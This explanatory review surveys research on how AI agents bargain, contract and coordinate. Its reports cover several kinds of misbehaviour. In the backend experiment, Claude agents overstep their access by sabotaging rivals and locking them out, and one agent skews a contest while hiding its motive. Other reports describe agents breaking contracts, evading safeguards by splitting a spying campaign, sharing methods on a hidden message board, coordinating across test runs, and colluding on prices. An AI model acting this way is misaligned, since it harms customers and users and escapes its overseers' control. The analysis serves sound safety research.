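The judge then writes the six terms into the file. When Red moves to (0,1), the game takes a blue chip from Blue, even if Blue no longer wants to give it up. Red uses its own chip to move next to the red square (1,1). If both players keep to the routes they discussed, each gives up six chips in all and scores 70, the best possible joint result. Blue's bluff and Red's mistakes do little harm because the agents have to name every square and can check each one against the board.

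### Where contracts helped and where they did not

Coded contracts over squares helped mainly by replacing promises that a player might break. When payment came later, these contracts raised the joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. In a second version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot, so they had less need to trust each other, and the same kind of contract raised the score only from 81 to 84 per cent.

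Agents did worse with natural-language contracts than with no contract on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 46 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with a coded one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four, so they had to arrange the rest during play. With natural-language contracts, the agents apparently treated the incomplete agreement as complete. They proposed about half as many further deals, and when they turned one down, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under coded contracts.

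On boards where only Blue needed help, coded contracts over squares raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to Red's. Contracts over points were often much less equal. On unequal boards, 39 per cent of them promised points to only one player. In one negotiation, Blue needed one red chip, and Red demanded all 20 of the points Blue would get for finishing. Blue offered 5, then 15, and finally agreed to give Red 18 and receive nothing if Red finished. Blue still stood to gain, because it would otherwise have scored zero.

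Knowing more about the other side also helped the stronger player, Red. On unequal boards, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. In Fearon's model, private information can prevent a deal both sides want, but here it also protected the weaker side from a worse deal.

Points contracts made little difference to the total score, perhaps because they rewarded players for helping but still let them refuse to pay for a square. When one player controlled the last squares before the goal, it broke 21 per cent of its promises there under a points contract and 30 per cent without one.

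### Agents from different developers

Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between models from different developers, all on boards where each player needed the other. GPT-4.1 played against either Haiku 4.5 or the smaller Qwen model.

Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 69.5 points and Haiku 60.5 when GPT-4.1 moved first. With a coded contract over squares, both averaged 60, which lowered their combined score from 130 to 120. Enforcement was therefore no advantage where both sides mostly kept their word.

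Qwen kept only 6 of its 133 promises. When it moved first without a contract, it averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2, because Qwen accepted GPT-4.1's help with its own moves and then stopped cooperating. A coded contract raised Qwen's average to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5. When GPT-4.1 moved first, the contract raised its average from 0 to 54. An agent can't know in advance whether an unfamiliar agent will behave like Haiku or like Qwen, but a coded contract protects it in either case.

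These games involved only three models and one type of board, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other mechanisms in a wider mix of models. It paired six agents in every combination across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without explicit reasoning.

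In these contracts, each action carries a payment to or from the other players. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A contract might require each player to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 2. If only one cooperates, it now gets 2 and the defector gets 1. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Each agent proposed a contract, and the group chose one by a vote in which agents could approve as many proposals as they liked. The chosen contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

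The other mechanisms were repeated play with the same partner, a reputation system with changing partners, and a mediator that could act for any player who delegated to it. The mediator follows a public plan, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). Without any mechanism, the agents scored 7. Reputation raised the score to 32 at best, repetition to 59, mediation to 70 and contracts to 80.

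The researchers then simulated what would happen if people kept switching to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 2. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99 or 100. This is encouraging for independently developed agents, because the mechanisms don't depend on every developer training its agent to be kind. But people in the simulation could only choose among existing models, not train new ones to exploit the rules. A high total can also be divided unevenly. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 on the same scale, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

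### Committing to one step at a time

A contract can be as small as a promise about the next move. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, built a framework around such promises, which they call a Markov commitment game. At each step, the agents go through three stages:

1. **Proposal.** Each agent announces the action it would take in the current situation.
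2. **Commitment.** Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. **Action.** If every agent commits, the environment carries out the plan. If even one refuses, all of them act freely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can therefore propose to cooperate without risk. If the other agent proposes to defect, the first refuses to commit and defects too. Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this game, and that both players do better under mutual cooperation. Unlike the program games in the previous section, this game never requires an agent to reveal its code or its plans for other situations.

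One-step promises fail when no single step benefits both players, because one of them would always refuse. In another of their games, a player who alone takes an advantage gains 2 and the other loses 1, while both get 0 if neither or both try to take it. If the players can commit to several steps at once, they can take turns, and each gains 1 every two rounds. Two firms that alternate weeks on a computing cluster would be making the same kind of bargain.

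The agents learned to cooperate in both games, but they were small programs that learned by trial and error, not language models. They trained together using the same method. In one version, each had to estimate the other's behaviour instead of seeing its decision rule, and they still learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though less steadily at first. No agent met a partner from another developer. The environment also enforced every commitment perfectly, and each agent could see the whole situation before it committed.

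### Contracts without an enforcer

Most commercial contracts run for some time and cover events that the parties can't fully predict. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied such contracts with nothing to enforce them. In their main setting, a customer hires a caterer to supply pizza, pasta and soup, and payments alternate with deliveries over eleven weeks. Ingredient prices can change, supplies can arrive short and stock can spoil. Only the caterer sees these problems or knows how likely they are.

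A contract's value to each side is what that side could expect to gain if each complied for as long as the other did. A good contract leaves both sides better off than no deal and has at least a 95 per cent probability that the parties can keep it. It is efficient if no other good contract would benefit one side without hurting the other.

In their account, a rational party earns as much as it can within the terms and stops complying once the other side breaks them. They acknowledge that a party can gain by breaking a one-off contract when there is no penalty. But they argue that a party is better off being reliable, because others will then agree to deal with it, and that repeated dealings or penalties can make compliance directly beneficial.

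Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine combinations of customer and caterer, six of which paired models from different developers. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing was uncertain, the contracts were fairly efficient. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Across all environments, about 15 per cent of agreements left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better than the language models.

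The researchers tested separately whether the models would carry out a contract. Each model faced a programmed partner that complied until the model broke the terms. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As caterers, the three models broke it in 16 to 42 per cent of games. In one example, Claude Opus 5 deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. The models were no more reliable when contracts were easier to keep.

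Breaking the contracts may not have been irrational. The models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and as a customer GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for the program that complied. The researchers had also generated the contracts for this test, so the models were not breaking terms they had negotiated themselves. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate of breaches to between 3 and 13 per cent, but it also removed much of their extra profit. A principal who cares only about profit might therefore leave those instructions out, so the other side can't safely assume that the model has received them.

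### What the contract leaves out

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in some situation, or if it requires something that has become impossible. In the catering study, clauses could deal with a missed delivery by allowing a substitute dish, reducing the next payment, moving the shortfall to a later week or ending the deal. The models wrote no such clauses unless the researchers prompted them to. Prompting produced more clauses but did little to make the contracts easier to keep. The caterer knew the odds of each kind of shock in advance, but it would be harder to write a clause for an event that neither side had imagined, such as a kitchen fire. The parties also couldn't renegotiate, which is how people often deal with gaps in a contract.

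Even a clause that covers the right event can be badly worded. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) describes real drafting errors that led to American court cases, including a contract that gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to remedy a breach. A contract written as code would have to specify one number, which removes the ambiguity but may lock in the wrong number.

Other terms have several reasonable meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily meant. The paper objects that this assumes one correct answer, whereas a judge would normally weigh several meanings and justify the choice. In Glass's experiment, models from different developers disagreed only on borderline questions, but contract disputes tend to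 be about such questions.

An enforcer can also misread terms that are clear. Wyse and colleagues found three errors among 1,155 moves that their judge had approved under natural-language contracts. In one, the judge let Blue use the contract to enter square (2,0), although the agreement covered only (2,1) and (2,2). This error rate is very low, but it excludes moves that the judge wrongly refused. The judge was also one of the models that played the game. An enforcer from the same developer as one of the parties may interpret an ambiguous term the same way that party does, so independent developers would have reason to bargain over the choice of judge as well as the terms.

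*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money and holders of a digital token vote on contested results. Language models that could look up public information mostly reached the same rulings as the voters, though this agreement doesn't prove that the rulings were right. The clarity of a bet's written rules didn't predict whether it would be disputed. Disputes seemed to depend more on how events unfolded, so careful drafting may prevent fewer of them than one might expect.

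*Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that penalizing a language-model agent after a breach would often have no effect, because systems often create an agent for one task and then discard it. The paper instead proposes building limits into the system, for example by stopping an agent automatically when it exceeds its budget. CT-Bench uses the same approach when it takes the promised chip at the moment of the move. Where enforcement cannot be built in, a penalty has to fall on the principal, and the legal effect of the agent's signature determines whether that is possible.

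Even perfect enforcement protects only the parties to a contract. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they studied could also support collusion. In the contract they tested, a payment gives each player a reason to cooperate. Two sellers could use the same kind of payment to reward each other for keeping prices high. Their customers would have no vote on the contract, and a judge that checked only whether the sellers had complied with it would enforce it.

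## Dividing work between agents with conflicting tasks

Before agents can sign a contract, they have to decide who will do what. In the classic model of this problem, two postmen arrive at the same post office with separate bags of letters for the same town. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) used this model to work out how automated agents could share tasks when each tries only to minimize its own work. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a harder problem, in which three agents had orders that could not all be carried out.

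### Two postmen and three streets

Two postmen must each deliver all their letters and return to the post office. They can exchange letters before they set out. Only the distance each one walks matters, not the weight of his bag. A postman's gain from a deal is the distance it saves him compared with delivering his original letters himself.

Suppose three streets lead out of the post office, each with one mailbox at the far end. South Street is 1 km long, North Street 2 km and East Street 4 km. Postman A has letters for North Street and East Street, so alone he would walk 12 km there and back. Postman B has letters for all three streets and would walk 14 km. If they exchange letters, only one of them has to go down each street. They then walk 14 km between them instead of 26, which leaves a saving of 12 km to share. Three of the possible divisions are:

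| A's streets | B's streets | A walks | B walks | A saves | B saves | Product of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | East, South | 4 km | 10 km | 8 km | 4 km | 32 |
| North, South | East | 6 km | 8 km | 6 km | 6 km | 36 |
| East | North, South | 8 km | 6 km | 4 km | 8 km | 32 |

The total saving is the same in every row, so efficiency alone can't determine which division to choose. Nash's rule selects the middle division, which has the largest product of the two agents' savings. In that division, B takes A's letter for East Street, and A takes B's letters for the other two.

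Nash assumed a continuous range of possible deals, but letters can't be divided. If there were no letter for South Street, the best available deals would save one postman 8 km and the other 4 km. The product of their savings is the same whichever postman saves more, so they would have to toss a coin.

### Offers that can only become more generous

Rosenschein and Genesereth had allowed each agent only one set of offers, made simultaneously. Zlotkin and Rosenschein let the postmen make repeated offers, under rules now known as the monotonic concession protocol. Endriss (2006) notes in *Bilateral Negotiation* that Rosenschein and Zlotkin coined the name in 1994, but that the basic ideas are older.

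In each round, both postmen propose a division at the same time. Each can repeat his last proposal or offer the other more, but never less. If either proposal gives the other postman at least as much as he is asking for, they have a deal. If both repeat themselves in the same round, the talks end and each delivers his own letters. The number of possible divisions is finite, so the talks must eventually end.

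The protocol does not specify which agent should concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein took a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which compares the proportion of its proposed saving that each side would lose by giving in. Suppose A proposes a division that saves A 8 km and B 4 km, while B proposes one that saves A 2 km and B 10 km. A would lose 6 of its 8 km, or 75 per cent, by accepting B's proposal. B would lose 6 of its 10 km, or 60 per cent, by accepting A's. B should concede because it would lose proportionally less and so has more reason to avoid a breakdown. When the percentages are equal, both concede. Each concession is just large enough that the other side would have to concede next.

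If both postmen start with the division that is best for themselves, the talks run as follows:

| Round | A proposes (A saves, B saves) | B proposes (A saves, B saves) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 0 | 0, 12 |
| 2 | 10, 2 | 2, 10 |
| 3 | 8, 4 | 4, 8 |
| 4 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

The economist John Harsanyi proved that two agents who follow Zeuthen's rule always end at the division with the largest product of gains. But a postman who is known to follow the rule can lose out in the last round. Suppose postmen A and B each have one letter for the same house. Under the rule both concede, and a coin toss decides who makes the trip. If B knows that A will concede, B can repeat his demand, and A makes the trip every time. To prevent this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have each postman choose at random in the last round between conceding and repeating his demand, which means that talks sometimes fail. Alternatively,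 the postmen can propose lotteries from the start, and then neither gains by departing from the rule.

This kind of stability matters for independently developed agents because a developer can publish such a strategy without inviting others to exploit it. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) imagine representatives of rival companies meeting to choose a protocol for their agents. Each company still writes its own agent, but the rules give it no reason to write a manipulative one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also ask that the rules treat agents alike regardless of who built them.

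### Hidden and invented letters

So far, each postman has known what is in the other's bag. If the bags are closed, they have to tell each other what they are carrying, and one of them may lie. Suppose A knows or guesses B's letters and hides his own letter for North Street. He now appears to need only an 8 km walk to East Street. The largest product comes from sending A to North Street and B to the other two, which seems to save each of them 4 km. A delivers the hidden letter along with B's letter to North Street, so he really saves 8 km instead of the 6 km he would have saved by being honest. B saves only 4 km instead of 6. B can't detect the lie by checking that A delivered the letters he promised to.

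A postman can also gain by inventing a letter. Suppose postmen A and B both have letters for the same two houses, one 1 km from the post office and the other 2 km away in the opposite direction. Each prefers the nearer house, because going only there saves him 4 km, while going only to the farther one saves 2 km. If both are honest, they toss a coin and each saves 3 km on average. But A could claim to have another letter for a farm 3 km beyond the nearer house. B won't accept that trip, because it is longer than delivering all his own letters. A therefore gets the nearer house, turns back there and saves 4 km.

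Lotteries can remove the incentive for both lies. Suppose a weighted coin decides which postman delivers everything, with odds that give both the same expected saving. In the town with three streets, an honest A carries all the letters with probability 3/7 and saves 6 km on average. If he hides the North Street letter, that probability falls to 2/7, but whenever B carries the declared letters, A still has to walk to North Street. His average saving falls to about 5.1 km. Inventing a letter is risky because B may win the job of delivering it and ask A to hand it over. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that when agents always settle on lotteries of this kind, no undetectable lie is profitable. A heavy enough penalty deters lies that can be detected.

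Their later work described a way around this. An agent can invent a task that it can produce on demand, such as a letter it would write if the other postman asked for it. Such lies can benefit a postman even under the lottery, and the liar often doesn't need to know everything about the other's tasks. This seems a serious weakness for software agents, which can create a genuine but pointless computing job in seconds.

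### When the goals conflict

Postmen never get in each other's way, so if the talks fail, each can still deliver his own letters with no more effort than before. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein drop this assumption and let one agent's actions help or hinder another's. In one of their examples, one agent wants a white block on top of a black one and another wants the black block on top of the white one, so no arrangement satisfies both.

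One proposal is for the agents to toss a coin to decide whose goal they will achieve. If A wins with probability *p*, and winning is worth *g*<sub>A</sub> to A and *g*<sub>B</sub> to B, the product of their expected gains is *p*(1 − *p*)*g*<sub>A</sub>*g*<sub>B</sub>. This product is largest at *p* = 1/2, even if one agent cares much more about winning. A fair coin can therefore waste value, which the agents could avoid if the one with more at stake achieved its goal and paid the other. An agent whose goal is already satisfied will refuse the toss because it has nothing to gain.

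Agents with incompatible goals may still benefit from sharing work that both goals require. Suppose each agent values its goal at 8 but would need 10 units of work to reach it alone, so neither would try. Most of that work is a step common to both goals, which they can complete together with 2 units of work each. They do this step first, then toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. The winner does 2 more units of work and gains 4 overall, while the loser loses the 2 units it contributed. Each agent gains 1 on average.

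In other cases both agents can achieve their goals, but only with extra work, and an agent can then gain by pretending to care less about its goal than it does. Suppose the joint plan has a light role that takes 2 units of work and a heavy role that takes 6. One agent values its goal at 3 units of work and the other at 6. The product rule gives the first agent the light role seven times out of eight, so it expects to do 2.5 units of work and the second agent expects to do 5.5. The second agent does more because it values its goal more.

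### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when agents with incompatible goals had no such rules to follow. The researchers ran three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. The researchers told one agent to rewrite this backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed.

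The researchers ran 120 trials per model and watched each trio for four hours. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment.

Conflict was the usual result with every model. The agents found that something kept undoing their work and quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They then sabotaged each other more and more aggressively, shutting down rivals' programs, cutting off rivals' access and disguising their own software. Mythos Preview reasoned that removing the other agents' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

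Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types. A trial ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining trials were still unsettled after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of trials ended in a truce. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached an outcome within two hours. Anthropic's count of truces includes some trials with both Mythos models in which one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. The company concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

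### How the truces came about and what they divided

The agents could reach a truce once they realised that the others were following contradictory orders and were not hostile. They left messages in shared places, such as text files or the notes that accompany code changes. In many of these trials they apologised, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

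In several trials, Mythos 5 agents settled the question themselves with a contest. Each language would have its own version of the application, and the best performer would take over the codebase. In one trial, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to let that motive show. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase and abandoned their users' orders.

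So one agent got the whole backend, as in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's coin toss, except that the Rust agent had helped to skew the odds. The contest at least favored speed, which a coin toss would not have done. But no user had said that speed was the priority. The Go user, for instance, might have chosen Go because the rest of the team could maintain it.

Whatever the agents agreed, at most one of the three users could have the shared backend in their requested language. When the agents stood down and called for help, all three users had to wait for a human decision. After the contest, only one got the requested language. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post about the experiment, describes this as a successful truce and a failed delegation. That seems right, though even a fair process would have disappointed two users. The agents' more serious failure was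 making the choice without asking any of the users.

A less drastic option, in principle, was for each agent to rewrite a separate copy of the backend and leave the users to make the final choice between three working versions. This would have used more computing time, but it would have fulfilled much of each order.

### What the postmen have and the Claude agents lacked

The postmen begin with a list of tasks, a set of permitted offers and a known result if talks fail, whereas the Claude agents first had to discover that other agents were involved. An agent whose new version keeps disappearing cannot tell from that alone whether another agent is malicious or doing its job. The agents' orders were private information of the kind Fearon describes, but revealing them would have had almost no drawback. A short note such as "I have been told to move this to Go" would have explained most of the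 apparent sabotage.

A postman who refuses every offer also does no harm to the other, who can still deliver his own letters. On the shared backend, each agent could destroy the others' work, so none had a safe result to fall back on. The first agent to lock the others out gained an advantage, which is Fearon's first-strike problem on a small scale. Once an agent had its own version running, it was like the agent whose goal is already satisfied, and had no reason to accept a coin toss.

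Monotonic concession would not have solved this on its own, because there were few intermediate offers to make, and a backend written half in Rust and half in Go might have satisfied nobody. The agents needed a rule for conflicting orders before the sabotage started, such as a lottery or an appeal to a human. Zlotkin and Rosenschein expected developers to settle such rules in advance. They also assumed that someone outside the negotiation would enforce the deal, whereas the Claude agents relied on each other to honour the truce.

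Some newer Claude models avoid conflict by working separately. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. They shared a goal, so the risk was poor coordination. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but many clashed and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and completed most of its changes. Telling one agent to act as chief executive made little difference.

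Keeping to separate files is an informal domain partition, in which each party controls its own part of the work. It avoids collisions with little overhead, but it doesn't help when every agent needs the same thing. Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests, as firms A and B might flood their shared cluster. In one trial they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

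### When an agent should stop and ask

Anthropic describes a tension between letting agents work unsupervised and having them stop and defer to a human when their instructions become ambiguous. Agents are of little use if they ask about every obstacle, but if they never ask, they may fight for hours over a mistake that a person could correct in a minute.

The postmen example suggests when an agent can reasonably accept a deal without consulting its principal. Any deal the postmen accept leaves each of them no worse off than having no deal, and all the letters still arrive, so the deal changes only how they carry out their orders. The Go and TypeScript agents, however, accepted a deal that cancelled their orders. A principal might well have agreed to that, but an agent can't infer this from an instruction to migrate a backend. It also seems right to ask before cutting off another agent's access,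 since this may harm someone whose interests the agent knows nothing about.

Asking the three users may not resolve the conflict, since they might disagree as firmly as their agents did, and none of them may have authority over the others. But they know things the agents don't, such as whether the choice of language matters or who owns the backend. The agents also have to decide what happens while they wait. If they all stop, the agent whose version is running has an advantage, and its user has less reason to reply quickly. Restoring the original Python version before stopping would be fairer, if the agents kept a copy.

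The blog post argues that agents should not have final authority in these disputes. It recommends restricting what each agent can change, letting the surrounding system halt a dispute, and having someone other than the agents judge whether they have completed a task. The researchers gave the agents both contradictory orders and the administrator rights they used against each other, a combination the post considers rare in normal use. The experiment therefore shows how such a conflict can develop, but not how often. Tighter access rights would have prevented many of the lockouts, though the orders would still have been incompatible.

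### What tests of single agents miss

Developers mostly test their models one at a time, which can easily miss a conflict that appears only when several agents interact. Anderson draws this lesson from three cases outside ordinary laboratory games in the review *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 26, 2026). In the first, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face and set up a hidden message board to share methods. In the second, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. In the third, a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards by dividing a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents.

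Anderson's main point is that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Each agent in the spying campaign could do something that looked innocent, while the group did something that a single agent should have refused. He cites research showing that agents which individually accept human correction can resist it as a group, and other work showing that monitors watching one agent at a time can miss a task divided among several.

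He finds few tests of this in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, the only one he identifies is Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing simulated businesses. Testing one agent may show that it is willing to cheat, but not whether cheating would spread through a group or whether the group would gain abilities by pooling its members' knowledge. In the backend experiment, for example, a Claude agent working alone on the migration would have had no rival to sabotage or negotiate a truce with.

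The evidence from the Hugging Face case is still incomplete. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models with weakened refusals. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group changed their behaviour. Anderson acknowledges both points and says outside investigations are continuing.

He also warns that training may solve one problem by creating another. OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. Agents that defer too readily may abandon their own task for a group's, as the losers of the backend contest came close to doing. But agents trained to resist exploitation may hold on to their goals too stubbornly, start conflicts, or exploit others, as some models have done by forming price agreements.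 A test would need to check for both faults, because fewer turf wars could mean that agents had become too willing to give up their principals' orders.

### Copies are not strangers

Every trial on the backend used three copies of the same model, so the results are an imperfect guide to how agents from different developers would behave. Copies tend to act alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branches. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, yet they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude models.

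This similarity could bias the experiment in either direction. If one copy responds to an obstacle with sabotage, the others probably will too, and all three will escalate the conflict. But if one copy is ready to apologise, the others are also likely to be ready to accept, and all three will probably find the same kind of contest fair. Agents from separate developers would be less likely to make the same mistake, which is why Anderson recommends that the model monitoring an agent should ideally come from a different family. Separately developed agents would also be less likely to arrive at the same solution.

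A truce requires every agent to agree, so the 98 per cent rate for Mythos 5 applies to groups in which all three agents share its dispositions. A single agent that behaved like Opus 4.6 might have kept the conflict going. The experiment also does not show whether Mythos 5 would have trusted an apology from another company's agent, or whether that agent would have known to look for an apology in the notes attached to a code change.

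## Pricing agents that divide a market

The Claude agents harmed nobody by keeping to separate files while building a game, but a domain partition between sellers can harm customers by removing the competition they depend on. Two firms that would otherwise compete for the same buyers can each keep half the products, and both may earn more at the customers' expense.

### Two sellers and two products

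Suppose firms A and B both sell tea and coffee. Tea costs A 40 per unit and B 50, while coffee costs A 50 and B 40. Each month the firms decide how much of each product to bring to market, and each product sells at a price of 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the number of units of it they bring between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents these costs and this price formula.

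When the firms compete, each brings the amount that earns it the most, given what the other brings. If B brings *q* units of tea, A earns the most by bringing 60 − *q*/2. If A brings *q* units, B earns the most by bringing 50 − *q*/2. Both conditions hold when A brings 46.7 units and B brings 26.7, and tea then sells at 63.3. The result for coffee is the same with the firms reversed.

Now suppose A sells only tea and B sells only coffee. Without a rival, each firm does best by selling 60 units at a price of 70.

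| | Both firms sell both products | Each firm keeps one product |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Units of each product sold | 73.3 | 60 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Customers' surplus | 2,689 | 1,800 |

The customers' surplus, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they pay, falls by 889, or about a third. The firms together gain 711 of this, and nobody gains the other 178. Customers would lose more if the partition did not also leave each product to the firm that makes it more cheaply. If every unit cost both firms 50, dividing the market would raise prices from 66.7 to 75 and cut the customers' surplus by 44 per cent.

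Fear of retaliation can keep this partition in place without a contract, provided that both firms care enough about future profits. If B brought 20 units of tea to market, the price of tea would fall to 60. B would earn an extra 200 that month, and A would lose 600. But if A then started selling coffee again and full competition returned, B would earn 356 less in every later month than under the partition.

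### Language models that leave a product to their rival

Lin and colleagues tested whether language models would find this partition on their own. Two agents played for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Each could see its own results and the market prices for the last 15 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. It couldn't send messages or see its rival's profits. The revised study covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and each model played only against a copy of itself.

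In one run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each agent became the only seller of one product. Customers' surplus was about 73 per cent of its competitive level, compared with 67 per cent under the full monopoly in the example. GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the two firms' costs differed by only 1. Many of the other models divided it too, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers. Dividing a market hurts customers by raising the price, and a sole seller that keeps supplying as much as before doesn't raise the price.

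The agents' notes show that they noticed the market being divided. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that its competitor had "essentially exited B, allowing us to monopolize this segment". An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to watch whether its rival was attempting "coordination or market division".

More recent models behave similarly. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with three pairs of identical models and three pairs from different developers. With no rules against collusion, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of identical models, according to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

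Telling the agents in their prompts that collusion was banned made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs when the researchers published penalties and had a separate program watch the market and apply them.

### With messages and without

The agents in both of these studies divided the market without agreeing to do so. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which each seller holds back from competing because of how it expects the other to react. In explicit collusion, the sellers exchange proposals and accept them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counts a message as explicit collusion if it offers or accepts specific terms that would harm outsiders, such as a division by customer, product or territory. It doesn't count merely buying supplies together.

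In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, trade for 30 rounds in an auction where both sides post prices. The sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents. Groups of different models were not always less prone to collude than groups of one model. Pressure to earn more made the sellers collude sooner and more strongly, while oversight by a regulator reduced collusion.

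Anthropic ran a pricing experiment in the study that included the agents with contradictory orders. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they colluded explicitly, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent had already warned against a price war and proposed dividing the market, offering to "coordinate who covers which niches".

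When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs might also charge identical prices under fierce competition. Anthropic doesn't report how far these prices were above the competitive level.

### Sellers from different developers

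Lee's own experiment provides that comparison. Four sellers, run on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Lee ran each combination 20 times and scored the sellers' profits from 0 (competition) to 100 (monopoly).

| Sellers | Profit score | Average price | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Competition* | 0 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
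| *Monopoly* | 100 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| Four Claude | 79 | 1.91 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 72 | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | 1.51 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | −15 | 2.62 | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 2.08 | 0.35 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 | 0.98 |

The four GPT agents scored below zero because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator looking only at profits would have mistaken this for competition.

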